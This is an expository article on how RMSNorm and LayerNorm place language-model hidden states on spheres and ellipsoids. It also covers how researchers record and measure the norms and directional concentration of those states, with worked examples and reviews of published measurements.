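# The spherical geometry of final-layer hidden states in language models

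## How the last normalisation step places hidden states on a sphere

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before each prediction, the network computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, rescales it in the last normalisation step, and converts the result into one score for every item in its vocabulary. Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The rescaling puts nearly all of these points at a similar distance from the origin, so they lie close to a sphere or a stretched sphere. In many models, they are also concentrated towards one part of it.

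### From text to token scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and is used as a reference case in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026). A table of learned numbers assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, and a second table adds a vector for the token's position in the text. The length d is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

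Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Its attention module computes a vector a from the current token and the tokens before it, and its multilayer perceptron (a small network that treats each token separately) computes a vector m. The new hidden state is the old one plus a plus m. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its vectors tend to grow longer with depth (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, 2024), so models normalise a copy of the stream before passing it to each module.

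After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more to produce the final hidden state. It multiplies this state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers per vocabulary token, to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The system draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

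### Norm, direction and cosine similarity

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Dividing a vector by its norm keeps its direction and gives a point on the unit sphere, which in two dimensions is the unit circle. For (3, 4), that point is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (6, 8) has norm 10 and the same direction, so it gives the same point.

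Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, after each vector is scaled to length 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees. Vectors with the same direction give 1, perpendicular ones such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0, and those with opposite directions give −1.

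A logit is the inner product of the final hidden state and one row of the unembedding matrix, so it equals the product of their norms times the cosine of the angle between them. If every final hidden state had the same norm, a given token's logit would vary between contexts only with that angle.

### RMSNorm and the radius √d

The usual form of the last normalisation step is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a cheaper substitute for an older method, LayerNorm. It has since become the de facto standard, according to Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. RMSNorm divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries:

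RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d) = ‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the norm of x. Dividing by this quantity gives

x / RMS(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

The factor x / ‖x‖ is the direction of x and has norm 1, so the output has norm √d for any input. For d = 4096, that norm is 64. In the two-dimensional example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13), whose norm is √2. The vector (6, 8) gives the same output. The step rescales every vector to lie on a sphere of radius √d without changing its direction.

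Zhang and Sennrich wanted this invariance to scale because they conjectured that it explains LayerNorm's success and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. They tested RMSNorm on English–German translation with a recurrent network, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets, against 22.6 and 23.6 for LayerNorm, and took 501 seconds per thousand training steps, against 665. The radius also seems to matter. When they divided by the norm itself, which puts every vector on a sphere of radius 1 regardless of d, the scores fell to 20.7 and 22.0, below those of the network without any normalisation. They hypothesise that a radius that grows with d makes the method more robust across vectors of different dimensions.

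Implementations add a small constant ε, often 0.00001, under the square root to prevent division by zero. The output norm is then √d / √(1 + ε / RMS(x)²), slightly less than √d. The difference matters only for vectors with very small entries. It is about five parts in a million when RMS(x) is 1, and nearly 5 per cent when RMS(x) is 0.01.

### The gain vector and the ellipsoid of logits

After the division, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number of its own. These d multipliers form the gain vector g, and the full step is

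RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x)

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gains typically start at 1, and training then moves them apart. Unequal gains stretch the sphere more along some axes than along others. With d = 2 and gains of 2 and 1, a circle of radius 1.41 becomes an ellipse that reaches 2.83 along one axis and 1.41 along the other. In d dimensions every output z satisfies

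(z₁ / g₁)² + (z₂ / g₂)² + … + (z_d / g_d)² = d

which is the equation of an ellipsoid with semi-axes √d·|gᵢ|. Zhang and colleagues point out that it remains a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute size. A lemma in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds that the ellipsoid is centred at the origin and that the gain alone determines its shape.

The gain has two effects that matter for any later measurement. One concerns length. If u is the direction of x before the gain, then

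‖z‖² = d · (g₁²u₁² + … + g_d²u_d²)

and since the squares of u's entries sum to 1, the bracket is a weighted average of the squared gains. The norm of a final hidden state therefore depends on its direction, but only within limits: with d = 4096 and gains between 0.45 and 0.55, it must lie between 28.8 and 35.2. Vectors that spread their weight over thousands of coordinates will usually stay well inside that range, because the averages come out alike. The gain also changes the typical length, and by a lot: after the first normalisation in the layers of Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured an average norm of 29.5, not 64.

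The gain can also change the angles between vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but gains of 2 and 1 turn them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Researchers who report cosine similarities therefore have to specify whether they computed them before or after the gain.

The logits also lie on an ellipsoid, because the unembedding matrix is a linear map and linear maps send ellipsoids to ellipsoids. In a model with d = 4096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they lie on a surface inside a 4096-dimensional subspace of the 128,256-dimensional logit space, much as a circle on a sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room.

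In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) used this fact to identify which model produced an output. They credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) with describing the constraint earlier. Companies that sell access to a model sometimes return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax output. These differ from the logits only by one constant added to every entry, and subtracting the mean from both removes the difference. Someone who knows a model's unembedding matrix and gain can then undo both and check whether the recovered vector has the norm that the normalisation step prescribes. If it does, the output almost certainly came from that model.

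Finlayson and colleagues tried this on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss. Each model's outputs occupy their own subspace of logit space, which would be enough to tell the models apart. To rule out that explanation, they projected each model's outputs into the subspace of every other model, keeping the predictions on shared tokens as close as possible to the originals, and then measured how far the recovered norms were from the prescribed value. The true source had the smallest deviation every time, by several orders of magnitude. The test even separated the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

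Forging such an output is hard because the forger must first find the ellipsoid. Determining a general ellipsoid takes d(d + 3)/2 points, which for d = 4096 is 8,394,752 complete outputs, and the known fitting methods need time that grows with the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo would cost over $150,000. They also extrapolated that the fit would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion parameters, though they offer this figure only as intuition. The fit worked on a toy model with d = 64, though it slightly underestimated the stretching factors, an error they attribute to ε.

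The identification test is the more useful result for the geometry. It confirms that the ellipsoid describes the outputs of real models to high precision, even with rounding and ε. It doesn't show where on the ellipsoid the outputs lie, because the test would succeed equally well if they covered the whole surface or clustered in one region.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones vector

Many older models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, multiplies them by a learned gain, and usually adds a learned bias vector.

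The part of x that points along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) is the vector whose every entry equals the mean of x. Subtracting the mean removes this part and leaves a remainder perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The standard deviation is the norm of this remainder divided by √d, so dividing by it again produces a vector of norm √d. For x = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3, the remainder is (−2, −1, 3), the standard deviation is 2.16, and the output is (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Its entries sum to 0 and its norm is √3. Every possible output in three dimensions lies on the circle where the sphere of radius √3 meets the plane of vectors whose entries sum to 0. Pakniyat proves that in general, before gain and bias, LayerNorm maps vectors onto a sphere of radius √d within the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. This sphere has one dimension fewer than the RMSNorm sphere, which has hundreds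 or thousands.

To test whether the lost dimension matters, Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens from Wikipedia articles through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. They measured the angle between the hidden states and the all-ones vector before and after each normalisation step in every layer. At 90 degrees, LayerNorm has nothing to remove. The table gives the average angles before normalisation. Its last column, added here for comparison, gives the standard deviation the angle would have if directions were uniformly random, which is 1/√d radians.

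| Model | Step | d | Angle to all-ones vector (mean ± s.d.) | S.d. for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1600 | 101.48° ± 3.20° | 1.43° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2048 | 89.63° ± 1.84° | 1.27° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2048 | 89.88° ± 1.84° | 1.27° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4096 | 88.74° ± 1.68° | 0.90° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4096 | 89.27° ± 1.58° | 0.90° |
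| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4096 | 89.47° ± 0.15° | 0.90° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4096 | 90.01° ± 0.15° | 0.90° |

Six of the seven averages are within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. The exception is GPT-2 XL, but even there the component along the all-ones vector accounts for only about 4 per cent of the squared norm. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is redundant. The two Llama models add support, because they were trained without the subtraction and still show no component for it to remove. The published version of the paper (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding from finished models to models during training.

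The average angles are less striking than they look, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The spreads are more surprising. The Llama angles vary about six times less than angles between random directions would, and the LayerNorm angles vary more than random, so neither group of hidden states behaves like a random scatter.

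There is also a case for keeping the mean subtraction. It is called redundant because the angles leave little to subtract, but that doesn't show that training goes equally well without it. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) reports that RMSNorm, because it leaves the mean unconstrained, can give a less stable output range and larger variation in activations across layers. The paper replaces LayerNorm with an exactly equivalent RMSNorm wherever the normalisation directly follows a linear layer. This works because subtracting the mean is a linear operation, which the preceding layer's weights can absorb. The choice of method changes little about the shape of the hidden states, since both put them on a sphere before the gain.

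### Near-constant length and a shared direction

The claim that final hidden states have nearly constant norms often appears with the claim that their directions gather around their mean direction. The two claims need separate tests.

Hidden states have near-constant length largely because of the normalisation formula. RMSNorm sets the norm to √d, ε lowers it by a usually negligible amount, and the gain reintroduces some variation, within limits that can be calculated from the model's weights. Measuring the norms is still useful because it shows how large that variation is, but the formula already predicts a small spread. This prediction depends on the model having a normalisation step. Zhang and colleagues list several recent designs, such as Dynamic Tanh, that drop the step and squash each coordinate separately, which bounds the entries without fixing the norm.

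RMSNorm does not by itself make hidden states gather around a shared direction. Before the gain, it rescales each vector without changing its direction, so any arrangement of directions is possible. Eight points on a circle have the same norm whether they are evenly spaced, with an average of zero, or packed into a narrow arc, with an average close to the circle. The gain cannot create a shared direction from an even spread either. Every point on an evenly covered sphere has an opposite, and multiplying both by the same gains keeps them opposite, so they still cancel. A bias can create one because it adds the same vector to every hidden state, but standard RMSNorm has no bias. In a model with RMSNorm, a shared direction therefore has to come from what the layers add to the residual stream, and finding out whether a given model has one requires recording its hidden states.

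## Recording hidden states and measuring their norms

The measured norm of a model's final hidden states can vary severalfold depending on where in the network the vectors are recorded, which tokens are included and which texts are run. For Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4096), published averages range from about 19 to about 140, while RMSNorm without a gain would give exactly 64.

### Three places to record

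A researcher can record the final-layer hidden state before RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, after that division but before RMSNorm multiplies it by the gain, or after both steps.

Before the division, the vector x is the residual stream after the last layer. The architecture doesn't fix its norm, so a narrow spread of norms would be an empirical finding about the trained network. After the division but before the gain, the norm is √d for every token, so measuring it mainly checks the recording code. After the gain, the vector z is the final hidden state, and its norm varies within limits set by the gains.

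Software usually does the division and the multiplication in one module, so it rarely outputs the intermediate vector. That vector is easy to compute by dividing x by its root mean square or each coordinate of z by its gain.

The average norm after the gain is hard to compare across models because its scale is arbitrary. Doubling the gains and halving every entry of the unembedding matrix would double the norm of the final hidden states, for example from 140 to 280, without changing the logits. The relative spread of the norms doesn't depend on this scale, so it is a better basis for comparison.

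### What the Transformers library returns

Many researchers read hidden states with Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face. According to the library's *Model outputs* documentation page for version 5.10.2, a model can return `last_hidden_state`, the last layer's output vector for each token. It can also return `hidden_states`, a list of the embeddings followed by each layer's output, so a 32-layer model gives 33 entries.

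Hugging Face warns that the last entry of the list doesn't always equal `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. The phrase "output of the last layer" can therefore refer to x in one model and z in another. This ambiguity is most likely to affect people who load a model together with its unembedding matrix. The standard output then contains the logits and the list but no separate `last_hidden_state`, so they will naturally take the last entry of the list.

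For any model, one can check whether a vector was recorded before or after the final normalisation by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and comparing the result with the model's logits. If they match, the vector was recorded after the normalisation, including its gain. If they match only when the normalisation is first applied to the vector, it was recorded before. A few models transform their logits further, and the test must include that step. As a geometric check, dividing z by the gains, coordinate by coordinate, must give a vector of norm √d, which is the property that Finlayson and colleagues used to identify models. Alternatively, a hook, which is a function that runs whenever a module does, can save the normalisation module's input and output in the same pass.

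Without such a test, it is easy to normalise twice. Suppose d = 2, the gains are 2 and 1, and x is (1, 1), which points at 45 degrees. The correct final hidden state points along (2, 1), at 27 degrees. A second pass through the same module turns it to point along (4, 1), at 14 degrees. Over many tokens, the norms from the second pass would probably still be nearly constant, so a histogram of them would not reveal the mistake.

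When the library generates text and reuses stored results for earlier tokens, `last_hidden_state` contains only the newest token's vector, so a script has to collect the vectors at every step. Some models, such as BERT, also return a `pooler_output`, which is the first token's vector after an extra linear layer and a function that maps every entry to between −1 and 1. These extra steps change the vector's norm, so it no longer reflects the final normalisation.

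Low numerical precision can also distort the measured norms. Models often run in 16-bit formats, and between 128 and 256, one of the most common, bfloat16, can represent only whole numbers. A norm of 140.4 becomes 140 in that format. If the true norms vary by 1 per cent, or 1.4 units, this rounding noticeably changes the shape of the histogram. Converting the vectors to 32-bit numbers before computing their norms avoids the problem.

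### Measures of spread and two baselines

The usual summary of a set of norms is the mean and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The norms 138, 140 and 142 have a mean of 140, a standard deviation of 1.6 and a coefficient of variation of 1.2 per cent. The coefficient doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all three norms leaves it unchanged. A histogram should accompany these two numbers because a broad bell and a narrow peak with a few extreme outliers can have the same coefficient.

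If the norms roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated coefficient of variation has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), where n is the number of independent norms. With 200 of them the error is 5 per cent, so a coefficient of 0.020 could easily be 0.019 or 0.021. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the effective n may be closer to the number of passages than to the number of tokens.

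A coefficient of variation is hard to interpret without a baseline. For hidden states recorded after the normalization layer's division but before its gain, the baseline is zero, and any spread in their norms comes from ε or rounding.

For vectors recorded before the division, a useful baseline is random noise. Suppose that the d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each squared coordinate then has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. Adding up d of them gives a squared norm with mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d), so its coefficient of variation is √(2/d). Taking the square root halves a small relative spread, which leaves

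coefficient of variation of the norm ≈ 1 / √(2d)

If the coordinates of a d-dimensional vector are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the vector's norm is about 1/√(2d) times the mean norm. This baseline ratio is 0.011 for d = 4096 and 0.026 for d = 768, as in GPT-2 small. With d = 4096 and σ = 1, nearly all the norms fall within about 2 units of 64, even though the vectors have not been normalised.

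High dimension alone therefore produces nearly constant norms. If a researcher measured a 1 per cent variation in norms before the last RMSNorm, they would be no more constant than the norms of independent noise. A larger variation means that the coordinates depart from the noise model. A few coordinates may have much larger variances than the rest, or the whole vector may be longer for some tokens than for others.

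When the coordinates are independent but have unequal variances σᵢ², the formula still holds if we replace d with an effective number of dimensions, (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴. A coefficient of variation of 8 per cent would then correspond to about 78 effective dimensions. This is only one interpretation, because token-to-token changes in overall scale could also produce the 8 per cent.

### How unequal gains bring the spread back

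An example with four coordinates shows the spread at each recording point. The gains in the table are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and √d is 2.

| Before RMSNorm | Norm | After the division | Norm | After the gain | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4.00 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1, 1, 0.5) | 2.50 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.46 | (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 2 | (3.46, 0.58, 0.58, 0.29) | 3.57 |
| (1, 1, 1, 3) | 3.46 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 1.73) | 2 | (1.15, 0.58, 0.58, 0.87) | 1.66 |
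| Coefficient of variation | 0.07 | | 0 | | 0.30 |

The division removes all the spread in the norms, and the gain then creates a new spread, which in this example is larger than the original. The second vector ends up longest because most of its length lies along the coordinate with the largest gain, and the third ends up shortest because most of its length lies along the coordinate with the smallest gain.

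With thousands of coordinates, the effect is usually much weaker. If the directions were uniformly random, the coefficient of variation after the gain would be approximately

(coefficient of variation of the squared gains) / √(2d)

If d = 4096 and the gains vary by 10 per cent around their mean, the squared gains vary by about 20 per cent, but the norms vary by only 0.2 per cent. Each vector's length is spread over so many coordinates that the average gain is nearly the same for every vector.

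This argument fails when a few coordinates account for much of the length. This happens in models with outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest in nearly every hidden state. Suppose one such coordinate has twice the gain of the others. If, before the gain, it accounts for 20 per cent of the squared length for one token and 30 per cent for another, the second token's final hidden state is 9 per cent longer. A spread of several per cent in the norms after the gain therefore suggests that the directions are far from random.

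### Choosing tokens and texts

The choice of tokens can matter more than the recording point. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured norms in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using ten text collections that included web pages, news, stories, scientific papers, questions and computer code. Some measurements cover only the last token of each prompt, while others cover all prompt tokens or the tokens the model generated in reply.

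The table gives the coefficients of variation of the hidden-state norms, averaged over the ten collections. The hidden states come from the residual stream three quarters of the way through each network, for example after layer 24 in the 8B Llama models. These vectors have not passed through the final normalisation, so the relevant baseline is the 1 to 2 per cent variation in the norms of random noise.

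| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

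The jump from 8 to 140 per cent in the first row comes from pooling token positions whose typical norms differ greatly. The first token is the main cause. In the Llama and Qwen models, its norm can be disproportionately large, which Aparin and Gaintseva link to its role as an attention sink, a token that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its content.

A single abnormal token can greatly increase the coefficient of variation of the norms. If the first of 100 tokens has norm 300 and the other 99 have norm 10, the mean is 12.9, the standard deviation is 28.9 and the coefficient of variation is 224 per cent. The same abnormal token gives 258 per cent in a passage of 20 tokens and 89 per cent in one of 1,000, so a coefficient pooled over all tokens depends partly on how long the texts are.

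Aparin and Gaintseva also computed the spread one position at a time, comparing the fifth tokens of all texts with each other, then the sixth, and so on. The coefficient leveled off after the first few positions, which supports dropping several tokens from the start of each text or reporting them separately.

Dropping the first token is still useful when recording after the final RMSNorm. The division gives every token the same norm, but the first token's direction can remain unusual, and the gain then turns differences in direction into differences in length. A vector with nearly all its length in one coordinate ends up with a norm close to √d times that coordinate's gain, regardless of the typical norm. The first token would also distort any later analysis of directions.

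Using only the last token of each text avoids the problem and provides one independent sample per text, but it may cover a narrow range of cases. Many prompts end in the same punctuation mark or in a fixed template, and the norms of identical tokens in similar contexts will naturally agree. In every model except Gemma, the generated tokens in the table vary more than the last prompt tokens. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, stands out at 89.6 per cent. Aparin and Gaintseva describe it as less stable when it generates freely.

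The coefficient also depends on the texts. For the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was 5.2 per cent on biomedical questions and 13.2 per cent on news articles. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, it ranged from 4.7 per cent on biomedical questions to 9.0 per cent on web pages. Gemma had the widest range, from 17.5 per cent on biomedical questions to 88.1 per cent on scientific papers.

These differences don't follow a simple rule about genre. Scientific papers gave the highest value in Gemma but only 6.7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, below its average of 8.0. Comparing two models fairly therefore requires the same texts for both, and one collection of texts isn't enough to characterise either model.

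### Last-token norms of 140 and 300 to 330

The most direct measurement of final-layer norms comes from Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. To justify a spherical model of hidden states for a detector of false answers, they plotted histograms of the norms of last-token vectors. The norms were around 140 for Llama 3.1 8B and around 300 to 330 for Qwen 2.5 7B (d = 3584). Park and colleagues took this as support for treating the vectors as points on a sphere, but they gave no standard deviation for either model.

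Both figures are well above √d, probably because of the gain. Dividing each reported norm by √d estimates the typical gain.

| Model | d | √d | Reported norm | Typical gain (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4096 | 64 | about 140 | about 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3584 | 59.9 | 300–330 | 5.0–5.5 |

The last column is inferred on the assumption that Park and colleagues recorded the vectors after the gain. This seems likely, because they present the near-constant norms as typical of embeddings after the RMSNorm layer. The estimate also weights each gain by the squared size of the matching coordinate, so if a few coordinates dominate the hidden states, it mostly reflects their gains and may differ from the plain average.

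If the inference is right, the final gains stretch the vectors. Some earlier gains shrink them. Gupta and colleagues measured an average norm of 29.5 after the first normalisation in the layers of Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a typical gain of 0.46. The inference is easy to check because an open model's published weights include its final gain vector.

If the vectors were instead recorded before the final normalisation, 140 and 300 to 330 would be norms of the raw residual stream, and the gains could not be inferred from them. A narrow histogram would then be more interesting, because no formula would guarantee it.

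If the Qwen range of 300 to 330 covers nearly the whole histogram, the norms have a standard deviation of about 7 to 9 and a coefficient of variation between 2 and 3 per cent. The norms are close enough to constant for many purposes, but their relative spread is about twice the 1.2 per cent of random noise at d = 3584. If the directions were uniformly random, the squared gains would need a standard deviation about twice their mean to produce this spread. Less extreme gains would be enough if a few coordinates accounted for a varying share of the hidden states' length.

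Park and colleagues ran their detection experiments on short answers to questions from four datasets of general knowledge, trivia and science. In the appendix with the histograms, they don't identify which texts supplied the vectors. If the vectors came from the same short answers, the last tokens came from a narrow range of contexts, and the norms may vary more in ordinary prose.

### An average of 18.8 for the same model

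Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, report a much smaller norm for Llama 3.1 8B, averaging about 18.8 on each of four kinds of writing: scientific abstracts, news summaries, user reviews and stories. They measured it while building a detector of machine-written text. They plotted histograms of the norms for Llama, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-J 6B (an older open model), and describe the norms as tightly concentrated in all three.

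Unlike Park and colleagues, Liang and Li take vectors from the last eight layers, not only the final one, and from the final 20 per cent of each text's tokens. To represent a text, they first average all these vectors and then work with the result. Their main test texts are about 267 tokens long on average. For a text of that length, they combine vectors from about 53 tokens in eight layers, more than 400 in all.

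Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. More generally, if n vectors all have norm r and the average cosine similarity between different ones is c, their average has norm

r · √(c + (1 − c) / n)

For large n this is close to r√c. Vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 shrink by half.

Averaging alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 140 and 18.8. If all the vectors had norm 140, the formula would give an average cosine similarity of about 0.016. The states of one token in neighbouring layers are bound to resemble each other, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. If those states were identical, their similarity alone would account for the whole 0.016, and different tokens of the same passage would have to be perpendicular on average, which is improbable for tokens that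 share a context.

The recording point probably accounts for much of the rest. The states from seven of the eight layers come from inside the network, before the final RMSNorm and its gain, so they are likely to be shorter than 140. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms grow with depth, which makes the earlier layers shorter still. Given the library behaviour that Hugging Face describes, the state from the last layer could have been recorded before or after the final normalisation. If it was recorded after the gain and had norm 140, it could add up to 140 / 8 = 17.5 to the length of the average, nearly all of 18.8. If it was recorded before, all eight states would be on the scale of the raw residual stream. The reported mean is compatible with both.

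The value 18.8 is therefore not the radius of the sphere on which RMSNorm places the final hidden states. The average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, and its norm depends on how closely their directions agree. Liang and Li attribute the near-uniform norms to the root mean square normalisation in modern models, but this explanation applies to individual vectors after the normalisation, and they measured averages of vectors taken mostly before it.

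The tight histograms suggest that, within each model, texts of these four kinds produce average vectors with similar norms. But averaging over hundreds of vectors smooths out differences between tokens, so individual norms could vary much more than the histograms show.

### Spread by layer in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva also measured the coefficient of variation of the norms layer by layer for the last prompt token. The Llama and Qwen models had relatively concentrated norms in the middle and later layers. Three quarters of the way through the network, their average coefficients of variation were between 6.0 and 8.8 per cent, several times the level of random noise. Gemma 2 9B had much larger variation in most layers.

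In all seven models the coefficient was lowest after the last transformer block. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that norms become more concentrated towards the end of the network. This conclusion depends on whether they recorded the last state before or after the final normalisation. "After the last block" literally means the raw residual stream, but the last entry of the library's list may already be normalised, depending on the model.

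If the last state was already normalised, the normalisation partly explains the low value. Dividing by the norm would have removed all variation in length, leaving only the variation due to the gain. Every model would then have its minimum at the last point, including Gemma, however widely its norms varied in earlier layers. All seven models share this pattern, which fits the explanation well but doesn't rule out a real trend.

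A real trend would be harder to explain. The final RMSNorm discards the length of x, so, apart from the tiny effect of ε, that length doesn't affect the prediction for the current token, and training doesn't directly push the network to equalise it. Low variation could still arise in other ways, for example if the last layers added a large and nearly identical vector to every state. In the base Llama model, the lengths of the generated tokens' states had a larger spread in the later layers, which is also evidence against a general trend.

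Recording the input and output of the final normalisation module on the same tokens would distinguish between the two explanations. If the input norms also varied less than the norms of states from earlier layers, the concentration would be a property of the trained network.

Aparin and Gaintseva propose that Gemma's large variation is caused by its architecture. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each attention module and multilayer perceptron. The hypothesis is plausible but untested, because their sample contains only one Gemma model, which differs from the others in more than this feature. It could be tested on other models with the same arrangement.

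The nine models in these three sets of measurements all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have different gain vectors, so these figures don't give their typical norms.

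## Measuring how tightly directions gather around a mean

Near-constant norms put the final hidden states on a sphere, but they could still be spread evenly over it or concentrated in one part. Researchers measure this concentration with either the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states or the norm of the average of their unit vectors. In a large sample, each number determines the other, but it is often unclear which one a published figure refers to.

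### Average cosine similarity and mean resultant length

Dividing each of n hidden states by its norm gives n unit vectors. Their average pairwise cosine similarity is the mean inner product over all pairs of different vectors. Their mean resultant length, R, is the norm of the average of the n vectors. Rescaling that average to length 1 gives the mean direction. If R is 0, the vectors sum to zero and there is no mean direction.

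For example, the average of the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) is (0.73, 0), so R is 0.73 and the mean direction is (1, 0). The three pairwise cosine similarities are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.28, which average 0.31.

In large samples the two numbers have a simple relation. Let u and v be two directions drawn independently from the same population, and let m be the population's average vector. The inner product of u and v is the sum of d products uᵢvᵢ. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of each product is mᵢ times mᵢ, so

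E[u · v] = m₁² + m₂² + … + m_d² = ‖m‖² = R²

where E stands for the expected value. The expected cosine similarity is R squared, so an average cosine of 0.25 means that R is 0.5. This holds for any shape of distribution, but it requires independent draws and a large sample. The three vectors above are too few: their R² is 0.54, not 0.31.

R² also determines the variance of the directions. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) uses the identity that the mean squared norm of a set of vectors equals the squared norm of their average plus their total variance. For unit vectors, this becomes 1 = R² + variance. An average cosine of 0.25 therefore means that the shared component accounts for a quarter of the squared length, and the differences between tokens account for the rest.

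### Token to token or token to mean

A researcher can also compare each hidden state with the mean direction m/R. The expected cosine is then

E[u · m/R] = ‖m‖² / R = R

For the same set of hidden states, comparing tokens with the mean gives R, and comparing tokens with each other gives R².

| Average cosine between two tokens (R²) | Average cosine of a token to the mean (R) | Matching angles |
|---|---|---|
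| 0.01 | 0.10 | 89° and 84° |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 76° and 60° |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 60° and 45° |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 36° and 26° |

A reported cosine of 0.5 could therefore correspond to either the second row or the third. The two versions differ most, by 0.25, at R = 0.5.

The most cited study of the subject, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), mixes token-to-mean and token-to-token cosines. He measured how similar the words of a sentence are by comparing each word's vector with the sentence average. To correct for the general crowding of directions, he subtracted the average cosine between random words. Even a sentence of randomly chosen words would have a positive score after this correction, because R is larger than R² whenever R lies between 0 and 1. He reports that in BERT, an older bidirectional model, words in the same sentence are more similar than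 random words in every layer. Part of that difference comes from the formula, and his comparison doesn't show how much.

Papers use similar names for different measures. Ethayarajh's "intra-sentence similarity" compares words with a sentence mean, whereas "Intra-Sim" in Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) is the average cosine between occurrences of the same token in different contexts. Other studies report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so an average distance of 0.24 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.76.

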